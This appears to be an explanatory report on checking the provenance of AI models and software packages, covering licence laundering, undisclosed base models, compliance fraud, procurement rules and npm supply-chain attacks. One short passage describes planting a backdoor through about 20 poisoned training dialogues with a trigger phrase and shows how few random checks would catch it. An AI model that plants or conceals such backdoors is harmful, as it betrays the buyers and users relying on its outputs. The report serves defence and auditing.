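| Model name and version | 100% |
| Description | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
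| Intended use, information about training, evaluation metrics | 0% |

A bill can be formally valid yet contain little information about the model, because the four required fields, in the first row, identify only the document and its format. The generator can fill them in without any information about the model. A program that checks whether the file follows the standard would accept it with no datasets, limitations or test results.

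Checking for empty fields doesn't help much either. Nearly every bill had a description, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 had more than placeholder text. None of the fields they report on names the base model, which is the first thing the firm would want to know about an adapter.

The generator also gives each bill a completeness score out of 100. The average was 54.31 and the highest 68.7. The required fields account for 20 points. Items describing the model's data, limits and risks account for another 30, of which the average bill earned about six. A purchasing rule with a minimum score of 50 would have accepted more than three quarters of the sample. Many of the 269 top-scoring models were compressed or redistributed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma, so a high score does not show that the uploader documented its own work carefully.

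The generator probably caused the zeros in the last row, and it may also partly explain the low figures above them. It is hard to believe that none of nearly 98,000 model pages described an intended use, and Erfan and colleagues accept that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The dataset figure is far above the licence audit's 7.1 per cent. The main reason seems to be that this study left out the rarely downloaded models, though its snapshot was also later.

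If the supplier sends an AIBOM for the adapter, the firm should therefore ask who made the AIBOM and what sources they used. The supplier can add information if it fills in the AIBOM from its training notes, but an AIBOM generated from its model card will have the same gaps as the card.

### Licences that change along the chain

The licence row of the supplier's card looks complete, but it covers only the adapter. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) use "licence laundering" to mean the loss or replacement of legal rights and obligations as an artifact moves along a supply chain. It happens when a dataset with no declared licence goes into a model that has a definite one, or when a model carries a different kind of licence from the data behind it. The study can't establish the intent that "laundering" suggests, because it compares labels, and a developer who never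 looked at the datasets' licences produces the same pattern as one who hid them.

The main example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It is labelled Apache-2.0, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. Its publisher declares 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared licence, and by default the creator of an unlicensed work keeps all rights. Three have share-alike terms, which require anyone who publishes a derived work to keep the same terms. The other nine raise neither problem. A developer who reads only the model's label won't learn about the missing licences or the share-alike terms.

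The model may still be lawful. Courts have not settled whether a trained model is a derived work of its training data, and in the United States a developer may argue that training was fair use, an exception to copyright that judges decide case by case. But the model's publisher could license only the rights it had, so an Apache-2.0 label can't supply permission that the creators of nine datasets never gave. A lawyer can at least work through this case, because the publisher listed all 21 datasets.

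Jewitt and colleagues measured how common the pattern is by linking datasets to the models that declare them on Hugging Face, and those models to GitHub applications whose code loads them. This produced 232,270 chains, each containing a dataset, a model and an application. In 144,631 chains (62.3 per cent), at least one of the three had no declared licence.

A few popular datasets account for much of this. ImageNet-1K, a standard image collection for training computer vision models, has no declared licence on Hugging Face. In the study, it is linked to 243 models and, through them, to 1,709 applications. Among datasets without a licence, the most used tenth account for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model then acquired one. The 62.3 per cent is a share of routes, not artifacts, so clear terms for a handful of datasets would remove a large part of it.

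The researchers then took the 87,639 chains in which all three parts had a declared licence and checked whether the application kept the dataset's licence category. Permissive terms were kept in 95.1 per cent of cases, but every category with heavier obligations was kept in under 7 per cent. Share-alike terms, for example, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains.

Different obligations disappear at different steps. Copyleft licences require anyone distributing a derived work to release it under the same terms. They passed from dataset to model in only 0.9 per cent of cases, but from model to application in 39 per cent. Licences written for machine learning, which often forbid uses such as surveillance, passed from dataset to model in 55.8 per cent of cases, but from model to application in only 4.2 per cent. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, yet 314 of the 321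 applications that use it and declare their own licence had dropped it. Jewitt and colleagues point out that software developers have had tools for handling copyleft for decades but have none for restrictions on use.

Developers tend to put a permissive licence on their work whatever lies upstream, so a permissive label often "survives" by coincidence, and the 95.1 per cent is not evidence that anyone took care over permissive terms. The study notes that a category lost at the model can reappear at the application by chance. Laufer and colleagues found a similar drift when they compared models with the models fine-tuned from them. In their data, licences moved away from restrictive and commercial terms and towards copyleft as well as permissive ones, sometimes in conflict with the parent model's licence.

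Permissive licences also have conditions, and few publishers on Hugging Face supply what a user needs to meet them. Among entries with permissive labels, the February audit found the full licence text in 3.5 per cent of 1,015 datasets and 4.2 per cent of 4,077 models. Where a model had both the full text and a copyright notice, the notice also appeared in the application in 121 of 2,104 cases. According to Jewitt and colleagues, reuse without these files may fall outside the licence. The firm can deal with this part fairly easily by asking the supplier to put the licence texts and notices for the base model and the adapter in the signed folder.

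### Books3

A licence label can be wrong from the start. Books3 was a dataset of 196,640 books taken from Bibliotik, a pirate library. The rights holders had given no permission, but the dataset circulated under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive licences. Developers used it to train models including Anthropic's Claude, Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT, a finance model, and released them under their own terms. Users could not have learned from those terms where the books came from. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish group that represents rights holders, forced the dataset's withdrawal.

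Jewitt and colleagues offer Books3 as an example of laundering, but it also exposes a weakness in their measurements. A study that relies on labels would class Books3 as a dataset with a declared, permissive licence. Chains that began with it would count as fully documented, and they would also count as successes if the model and application had permissive licences.

They connect Books3 with Bartz v. Anthropic, a copyright case that three authors brought in California. In June 2025 the court held that training on the books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The claims concerned Anthropic's acquisition and storage of pirated books generally, so the sum is not a price for Books3.

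The developer's liability depended on how it had obtained its copies. A licence field does not record this, so the buying firm has to ask how the supplier got its dialogues as well as what terms apply to them. Jewitt and colleagues argue that downstream applications inherit a risk of takedowns and forced relicensing. That is plausible, but the defendant here was the developer, so the case does not establish that a customer would be liable.

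### Chains nobody can see

All the chain figures come from models whose publishers declared their training data, which leaves out more than nine in ten models on Hugging Face. Nobody knows whether the missing chains are better or worse. Publishers who disclose their data may also be more careful about licences, in which case 62.3 per cent is too low. But publishers may be most willing to name famous datasets such as ImageNet-1K, which have no declared licence, and then the figure would be too high for models without declared data.

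Data on bills of materials suggest that a publisher who is open about one thing won't necessarily be open, or careful, about the rest. Among models with both a declared dataset and a declared paper, 84 per cent of those without a licence had a description of their technical limitations, compared with 37 per cent of those with a licence.

The sample also favours popular models and applications. Publishers label their own models and datasets, and the study counted vague entries such as "other" as undeclared, which may have raised the total if some stood for real licences. It also excluded 32,161 chains with licence names that the researchers could not classify. These limits don't undermine the finding that a model's label is a poor guide to the licences behind it, but they mean the firm can't read 62.3 per cent as the probability that its own adapter has a licensing problem.

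### What a buyer may infer from a blank field

A blank field can mean that the item doesn't apply, or that the publisher described it somewhere else, doesn't know, or would rather not say. The item sometimes narrows this down. An adapter must have a base model, so a blank base model field can't mean that the supplier trained from scratch. A blank under limitations never means that there are none. By default, the law gives no general permission to copy or change a work that has no licence.

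An empty field on a public hub is weak evidence that the publisher is hiding something, because empty fields are so common there. Suppose that 93 per cent of publishers with nothing to hide leave the dataset field empty, and that 99 per cent of those with something to hide do so. An empty field then multiplies the odds of concealment by only 99/93, or about 1.06.

Jewitt and colleagues advise treating undeclared training data as a warning in itself. This is sensible if it means that the firm still faces the same risk as it would with an unknown dataset. But a missing declaration does not mean the supplier is dishonest, and rejecting every model that lacks one would leave few to choose from.

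Asking the supplier directly is much more informative than finding an empty field in the records, because the firm is a paying customer and a supplier that knows where its dialogues came from can say so in a sentence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in five suppliers with nothing to hide would refuse to answer, compared with four in five of those with something to hide. A refusal would then multiply the odds of concealment by four. An answer could still be false, so the firm also needs other checks.

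Suppose the supplier replies the same day with the base model's digest and the name of the web-text dataset, but says that a contractor provided the dialogues and that it doesn't know how they were written. The firm has learned that two of the blanks were due to carelessness. The third was there because the supplier itself doesn't have the information, so a better model card would not have filled it.

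### Filling the gaps automatically

Software can sometimes infer a missing entry from other files. Ajibode and colleagues built a tool for this called SemFin and tested it on 317,133 language models from Hugging Face. SemFin relies mainly on the configuration file, which a program reads to set up a model's structure before loading the weights. It trains a classifier on the names of the settings in this file and the tags from the model's page, using models whose entry is already known. The classifier then predicts the entry for other models.

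The method works because processing a model leaves traces. Compressing a model, for example, usually adds settings such as the number of bits per weight to its configuration file. In cross-validation, which tests predictions on models held back from training, SemFin correctly identified the architecture type in 97.8 per cent of cases and the processing method in 91.4 per cent.

The classifier identified the licence correctly in 78.6 per cent of cases, but that average mostly reflects the common licences. When the researchers counted each type of licence equally, accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent, because the classifier does worse on the rarer ones. Adjusting it to give rare licences more weight raised that figure to 71.3 per cent but lowered overall accuracy to 66.9 per cent.

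Even a correct prediction of a model's licence gives nobody permission to use the model. A configuration file can show that the weights take up four bits each, because the software needs that information, but it can't show what a copyright holder has permitted. SemFin predicts what publishers of similar models tend to write, so if they tend to replace restrictive terms with permissive ones, it will learn to do the same.

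The figures for processing methods are also uncertain. The version of the classifier that the researchers used was wrong about 17 per cent of the time on a separate test set. They applied it to 167,089 models with no known method, and the number of chains they could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788. But they had found the known methods by searching configuration files, tags and model names for telltale words, and the search had found nothing for the other models. The classifier's accuracy on models with such words may not carry over to models without them.

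One wrong entry in six may be tolerable in a map of the whole site, but it is too many for a single purchase, especially as SemFin always gives an answer. A buyer would often be better off with no answer than with a guess. The researchers compared SemFin with simpler methods that copy entries from related models, and these gave no answer for between 7.5 and 16.6 per cent of models.

The same files can be more useful to someone who just reads them. Configuration files often record the model from which training started. Ajibode and colleagues found an entry of this kind in the configuration files or model cards' metadata for 93.46 per cent of the models. Many entries were temporary locations on the developer's own computer, such as /tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x, from which an outsider can't identify the model, but others list a public model. If the adapter's configuration file lists a different base from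 the one on the card, the firm can ask the supplier to explain the discrepancy. Comparing the models' weights statistically can test more directly whether one descends from the other.

Ajibode and colleagues also suggest showing predictions to publishers as they upload a model. This seems the safest use, because the publisher can correct a wrong guess. If the firm enters a predicted licence or base model in its own inventory, it should mark the entry as a prediction. Otherwise the next reader will take it for the supplier's declaration.

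## Judging declarations that may be false

The contractor that sold the supplier its dialogues answers the firm's question by saying that its employees wrote all 20,000 of them. The supplier adds this to its model card and signs the folder again. The entry is now complete, but the firm still doesn't know whether it is true. If it turns out to be false, the firm will also want to know why, because a supplier that lied about the dialogues may have lied about other things, while one that trusted a bad source needs to correct only this entry.

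### How a false statement gets into a record

Suppose a language model actually wrote half of the dialogues. The supplier may have copied the contractor's mistake. Copied errors tend to keep their wording, so the same phrase, sometimes with the same misspelling, appears in several downstream records that all trace back to one page. A developer who repeated the MIT licence label on Books3 would have made this kind of error. The error need not benefit whoever repeats it, and an honest supplier will usually correct it once someone points out the source.

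In other cases nobody upstream said anything, and someone at the supplier wrote "human-written" on a form because it seemed likely. Claims made without checking are often absolute and undated. The supplier may sincerely believe the claim but can't say who established it or from which documents.

A supplier may also knowingly make a false declaration. Deliberate falsehoods usually benefit the supplier by making a model look more original, safer or easier to license than it is. Other files may contradict them, and the supplier may change its explanation as evidence comes out. But a careful liar keeps the paperwork consistent, so consistent records are poor evidence of honesty.

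A contractor may lie in a declaration that a supplier then repeats in good faith. The firm can learn a good deal by asking each of them how it knows the declaration is true. If employees wrote 20,000 dialogues, the contractor should have payroll records, instructions to the writers and dated drafts. The firm can ask for a sample of these, which an honest contractor can produce in an afternoon and a dishonest one would have to invent.

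### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026), Cursor reported a score of 61.3 on its own test, CursorBench, against 44.2 for the previous version. Cursor did not mention in its launch post that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

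A developer who posts as Fynn noticed an internal model name referring to Kimi K2.5 in responses from Cursor's programming interface and published it on X. Cursor confirmed the connection within days. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised clearer statements about provenance. Moonshot, which published the base model, said on its Kimi account that Cursor's use was authorised through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies.

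Cursor stressed how much it had added to the base model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, a different quantity because it leaves out later stages of training. Neither figure would help a buyer much, because a fault in the base model or a condition in its licence can remain after any amount of further training.

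The reports do not show that Cursor said anything false about the base model. Sanger called the omission "a miss", and an outsider cannot tell whether it was accidental or deliberate. Either way, a customer reading the launch post could easily have credited Cursor's training with the whole rise from 44.2 to 61.3, though some of it may have come from the base model.

Cursor later published a paper describing how it trained Composer 2 from Kimi's weights. It trained the next version, Composer 2.5, the same way, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* still lists that version's additional training data as undisclosed. Fynn was able to post the original discovery only because someone had left the model's name unchanged in Cursor's interface, so the known cases of undisclosed base models are probably a fraction of the total.

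### Pangu and Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model ended without an admission. Huawei released the model openly on 30 June 2025. Four days later, an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that the model showed "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, rejected the claim the next day, saying that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips.

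Zhang (2025) describes HonestAGI's two main pieces of evidence. One was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters, the weights that determine how a model relates words to one another. The other was a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

The notice suggests that Huawei's engineers used code from the Qwen team. Huawei's statement allows for this. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. But a developer can take someone else's code, which sets out a model's structure, and train entirely new weights with it, so the notice is compatible with both accounts.

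The correlation would be stronger evidence because it concerns the weights themselves. How strong depends on how often separately trained models of similar design score as high, which a single figure can't show. Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion parameters and Qwen has 14 billion, so if Huawei did start from Qwen, it must have restructured and enlarged the model as well as training it further.

HonestAGI's analysis was anonymous and later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Neither the deletion nor a firm denial shows that the analysis was wrong. A buyer considering Pangu Pro MoE should record its origin as disputed and, if the origin matters, have someone compare the weights independently.

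### Certificates that may be worth little

The firm might prefer a statement from someone other than the supplier. Software companies often show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor describes and tests their security controls, or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both are supposed to replace the supplier's word with an independent examination.

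In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for automating this work, of undermining that independence. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower alleged that Delve fabricated SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and steered customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. In *Delve*, the accuser, DeepDelver, published what it described as leaked reports and alleged that the company also hosted public pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place.

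*Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which is hostile to the company, states that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. Delve's chief executive responded by calling the source a hacker rather than a whistleblower. Y Combinator, the start-up investor, cut ties with Delve, and customers or others affected brought a class action. None of this is a finding that the reports were false.

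How the source obtained the reports has no bearing on whether they are genuine. The similarity is hard to interpret because auditors work from templates and much of any SOC 2 report is standard text. The typing error could also have come from a template. But the description of the customer's systems, the tests the auditor ran and the exceptions it found should differ between reports. If those also match across hundreds of unrelated companies, a shared template is no longer a good explanation.

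The auditor's client has reason to want a fast and favourable report, and the people who will rely on it usually don't pay for it. Delve promised in days what normally takes six to twelve months. A buyer can ask the auditor directly whether it issued the report, then check which systems the report covers and which tests failed. IANS warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may face the legal consequences themselves.

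For the letter-sorting model, the main question is who wrote the dialogues. Even a flawless SOC 2 report would not settle this, because it would cover how the supplier protects its systems and customers' data. The auditor would have had no reason to ask about authorship.

### The US government's self-attestation form

The US government tried to make suppliers' statements uniform. After a presidential order on cybersecurity in May 2021, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework of secure development practices. In memoranda issued in 2022 and 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then told federal agencies to obtain statements from software vendors that they followed NIST's guidance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains that the Cybersecurity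 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to write a common form and set up a central repository for these statements. The White House approved the form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

This self-attestation was about the vendor's working practices, and a vendor could follow all of them and still ship a product with a serious fault.

On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement in memorandum M-26-05. OMB objected to "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security (quoted in Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). It also argued that the old policy had neglected insecure hardware. Each agency now decides whether to use the form and whether to ask for an SBOM (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Morrison Foerster expects more uncertainty for vendors, who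 may now face different demands from different agencies.

Steve Lipner, who directs the software-security group SAFECode, disputed that the form was a burden. He wrote that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements and produce the evidence in the course of its work. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. If Lipner is right, careful vendors could complete the form with little extra work. Careless vendors could do the same by signing without checking, and the two can be told apart only if someone later examines the evidence behind the form.

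### The General Services Administration's AI clause

While OMB was loosening the general rule for software, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, was writing a new one for AI. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. The draft would have required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system they used to perform it, and to use only American systems with no components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". A contractor that relied on Composer 2 in good faith could have broken the ban on foreign components through a base model its supplier had not mentioned.

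GSA dropped the ban on foreign components in June after criticism from industry. It issued the final clause, numbered 552.239-7001, on 28 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data will go into or come out of that model. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules made without the usual rulemaking. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause remains in effect until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through a formal rule.

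Under the final clause, a contractor must make its best efforts to vet subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model. It must also disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone has modified the model to meet a foreign government's request or requirements, as MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports. Often only the model's developer will know. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor may depend on its model provider for these facts and may show its diligence with subcontractors' attestations and existing audit or certification material.

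Under the clause, a contractor can therefore collect a false statement from its model provider, file it as evidence of diligence and repeat it to the government in good faith. The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours of having "actual knowledge" of it, so a contractor that checks less closely has fewer violations to report. The government may run its own automated tests of the model, which could expose bias or inaccuracy but are unlikely to reveal which base model the developer started from.

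FedScoop reports that contractors need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, whose makers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. This exception doesn't cover models whose makers publish only the weights.

### Paying for a false statement

Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor that signs a declaration without checking it can be liable even if it did not intend to deceive.

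LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor that provides logistics services to the US Navy, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle the government's allegation that it had knowingly failed to comply with a NIST security standard. The allegation covered two contracts between May 2021 and March 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Alabama Defense Contractor to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act Cybersecurity* (2026). LOGZONE had rated its own compliance at 110, the highest possible score. National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports that government auditors examined the company in 2024 and gave it a negative score, which is possible because the method subtracts points for each missing control. No court decided whether the allegation was true, so the gap between the scores could reflect a lie or a form completed with no real assessment.

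Larger companies have settled too. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* (2026) reports that Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over allegations about one business unit's compliance on a defence contract. According to McLean (2026), a Justice Department official said in January 2026 that nine cybersecurity settlements had totalled $52 million the previous year. Hogan Lovells (2026) count seven settlements in 2025; the two counts may be based on different definitions or cover different years.

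Most of these cases began when a private person, often an employee, sued on the government's behalf and could claim a share of the money. Hogan Lovells adds that the government can rely on the false statement about security without showing that anyone broke into the contractor's systems, because it paid for security it did not get.

The firm with the letter-sorting model can't use this law because it is a private buyer. It would have to sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation and prove its own losses. Employees who know the truth about the dialogues would get no comparable reward for reporting it.

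### When a penalty deters

Suppose a false claim is worth G to a supplier, and the supplier has a probability d of being caught and losing P. On average, the supplier gains G − dP by making the claim. If it is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about this average, the penalty deters it only when dP exceeds G. For a claim worth $1 million with a 5 per cent chance of detection, P must exceed $20 million.

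The settlements above are much smaller, with nine totalling $52 million, an average of about $5.8 million each. A penalty of that size would deter a lie worth $1 million only if the chance of detection exceeded 17 per cent. This comparison is rough because nobody knows what the statements were worth to the companies, and a settlement leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and damage to a company's reputation. A supplier that expects to sell to the same customers for years has more to lose than one making a single sale.

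Penalties are also limited by what the supplier can pay. If the adapter's supplier has assets of $3 million, it can't lose much more than that whatever the contract says, and the chance of detection would have to exceed one in three. Contracts often set lower limits. Under GSA's clause, for example, a contractor terminated for cause owes at most 25 per cent of the affected order for decommissioning the system, though it may still have other liabilities.

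A signature raises d by making a false claim harder to disown, though it doesn't prevent the lie. To penalise the supplier, someone has to discover that the claim is false and prove that the supplier made it. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent and the supplier could plausibly disown an unsigned document half the time, d is 5 per cent. A signed statement that the supplier can't disown brings d close to 10 per cent, and the penalty needed to deter a $1 million lie falls from $20 million to about $10 million.

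The calculation is different for careless claims, because the supplier gains only the cost of the check it skipped. Suppose that checking the dialogues would cost $50,000, that there is a 10 per cent chance the contractor misdescribed them, and that a false claim again has a 5 per cent chance of detection. A supplier that skips the check then has a one in 200 chance of paying the penalty (10 per cent times 5 per cent), so skipping it saves money on average unless the penalty exceeds $10 million. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore often too weak to make small suppliers check. A buyer may do better to pay for the check or require a sample of the evidence as a condition of the sale.

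No penalty deters an error that the supplier has no reason to suspect.

### What spot checks can find

Since many suppliers couldn't pay a penalty large enough to deter them, raising the chance of detection is usually more practical. If the firm's own checks would catch a false claim half the time, the penalty needed in the first example drops from $20 million to $2 million. The firm can't examine all 20,000 dialogues, but it can choose some at random and ask the contractor for the writer's name, the date and an early draft of each.

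If a share f of the records is false, the probability that n randomly chosen records are all true is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 5 per cent of the records are false and 59 are checked, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 per cent.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 59 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
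| 50% | Practically certain | 5 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5.7% | 2,995 |

These figures are for a very large collection. In a set of 1,000 records with a single false one, 59 checks have a 5.9 per cent chance of finding it, and the firm would need 950 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

Spot checks are therefore good at exposing widespread false declarations. If a language model wrote half the dialogues, five checks would probably reveal it. If all 59 checks find nothing false, the firm can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the dialogues are falsely declared, but that could still be nearly 1,000 of the 20,000.

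The calculation also assumes that the firm chooses the sample and that checking a false record always reveals it as false. If the contractor chooses the sample instead, it will pick good records. If the contractor can forge convincing drafts for half of the machine-written dialogues, 59 checks of a collection in which 5 per cent of the records are false have only a 78 per cent chance of finding a false record.

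Someone who wants to plant a backdoor can keep the number of altered records small. If the contractor had slipped 20 dialogues into the 20,000 to teach the model to recommend payment after a certain phrase, the firm's 59 checks would have less than a 6 per cent chance of including any of them. The reviewer would still have to notice that something was wrong with the dialogue.

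## When the supplier itself has been compromised

A compromised supplier is a legitimate supplier whose accounts, systems or staff an attacker controls or influences. The contractor may have been one. Someone could have broken into its file store and added those 20 dialogues, and the contractor would then have sold the collection in good faith, with paperwork its staff believed was accurate. Contracts and penalties do little here, because the supplier doesn't know that anything is wrong.

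Checking the records also does little to help. When an attacker uses the supplier's real account or pipeline, the malicious product carries an accurate record with the signer, repository and build platform that the firm expects, so the firm's tools find no mismatch.

Suppose that among 10,000 releases, impostors published ten malicious ones and attackers inside legitimate pipelines published two. Perfect signature checks would reject the impostors' ten and accept everything else, including the other two. The checks would be well worth the effort because they would block five-sixths of the malicious releases, but they would not help the firm find the rest.

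### TanStack

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages on npm, 84 in total, in about six minutes, according to the advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). The malware stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and the keys that engineers use to log in to servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* cites the security firm Socket's claim that one of the packages had more than 12 million downloads a week.

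SLSA describes a three-step attack on TanStack. The project had a workflow, a scripted series of steps on its build platform, that ran code from outside contributors with the project's own privileges. The attacker proposed a change, and the workflow ran it. That code planted altered components in the shared cache, a technique called cache poisoning, and the next genuine release job loaded them. From inside that job, the attacker's code copied the short-lived token that identifies the job to npm and used it to publish the packages directly.

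The token was real, so npm and Sigstore accepted it. The attestations gave the right platform, repository and workflow, and SLSA calls them indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. TanStack stressed that nobody had stolen an npm token or compromised the publishing workflow itself. GitLab's advisory says only that nobody had modified the workflow. The attacker had interfered with the job that carried out the workflow's instructions, so even a customer who read those instructions line by line would have found them unchanged.

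If this had happened to the firm's inference library, the package would have satisfied the firm's rule, because the repository and platform would both have been correct.

The malware was also a worm. It spread itself by using the credentials it found to publish infected versions of its victims' own packages. SLSA reports that it reached more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral AI. LiteLLM, a project whose software passes requests to many companies' models, cites the security firm Aikido's count of over 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, the main public registry for Python. One of the PyPI packages was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the library that Python programs use to call Mistral's models. This package contains code and no model weights, so the attack is not evidence of a fault in any Mistral model.

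Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies the attack reached through TanStack. It gave investigators at Mandiant access to its logs, and they found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users. Grafana's customers had to rely on that investigation because their own signature checks would have passed even if someone had tampered with the code.

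### The dispute over Level 3

Several security firms, including StepSecurity, reported that the malicious packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. StepSecurity explained that the attacker had abused the legitimate release pipeline. The SLSA project agrees that the attestations were valid but denies that they were Level 3. It says that the platform did not isolate its builds or protect their signing credentials as that level requires, and that npm's built-in records reach only Level 2.

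The wording of the specification favours SLSA's maintainers, since it lists cache poisoning among the threats that Level 3 must prevent. But the maintainers have an interest in the answer, and their defence is partly true by definition. If failing to isolate builds disqualifies a platform from Level 3, no attack of this kind can ever count against Level 3.

Whether anyone could have known the level before 11 May matters more to a buyer. The attestation doesn't include how well a platform isolates its builds, so the buyer has to learn that from the platform's documentation or from someone who has assessed the platform. A purchasing tool that treated every valid attestation as Level 3 would have overrated all 84 packages.

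SLSA also concedes that a higher level would have blocked only part of the attack. Level 3 isolation would have stopped the poisoned cache, but SLSA has no rule against the misconfigured workflow that let a stranger's code run with the project's privileges. An attacker could use the same mistake to steal publishing credentials without touching a build. An independent party that rebuilt the packages from source on its own machines would have avoided the poisoned cache.

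### Two failed runs

Both of the workflow runs that published malicious TanStack packages ended with the status "failure". A failed run should not produce a release, and nobody was watching for one that did. The malware had broken the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, but by then the attacker's code had already published the packages with the stolen token.

SLSA notes that the standard tools for checking attestations ignore a run's outcome. In its view, an alert on any package published during a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert. According to devtake, which quotes the project's post-mortem, TanStack learned of the attack from a third party and described the broken tests as luck. Its maintainers couldn't remove the packages immediately because npm restricts the removal of versions that other packages depend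 on, and the malicious files stayed available for hours.

This alert takes little effort to add and is worth having, but a more careful attacker would avoid the mistake it detects. Malware that did not interfere with the tests would have produced the same attestations from runs marked as successful.

### Attackers who could change the source

TanStack's own source code remained free of malicious code. In two later cases, the attackers put their code in the official repository, and an ordinary release distributed it.

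According to SC Media, on 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the account of the maintainer of keyv, a library that stores temporary data and has roughly 127 million downloads a week. *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), a record in OSV, a public database of faulty and malicious packages, states that the attacker pushed malicious code to the source repository and made releases through GitHub's build platform. The packages therefore reached npm with valid, signed provenance. Level 3 isolation would have made no difference, because the malicious code was already in the source.

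Counts of the malicious releases vary widely, and the safest minimum is the 353 versions of 79 packages that the security firm SafeDep confirmed in the registry. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) reports that the company downloaded this maintainer's packages and found 11 malicious releases among them. The worm then spread to other publishers. Aikido reported at least 1,381 versions of 868 packages. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) gives both SafeDep's and Aikido's figures and warns that nobody could then reproduce Aikido's from a complete public list. CSA Singapore, the government's cyber agency, gives a figure of over 1,300 package versions in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026).

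The attack on dforge-mcp, a package that connects AI models to outside tools, was smaller, and the security firm CloudSEK reconstructed it almost minute by minute. Infosecurity Magazine reports that someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September. The attacker first changed three lines of the release workflow so that any change to the main branch would start a release, and fourteen minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without anyone's approval. The first malicious version failed to install. The second was the latest version on npm for just under 36 minutes, and CloudSEK found no evidence that it led to a successful break-in at any organisation.

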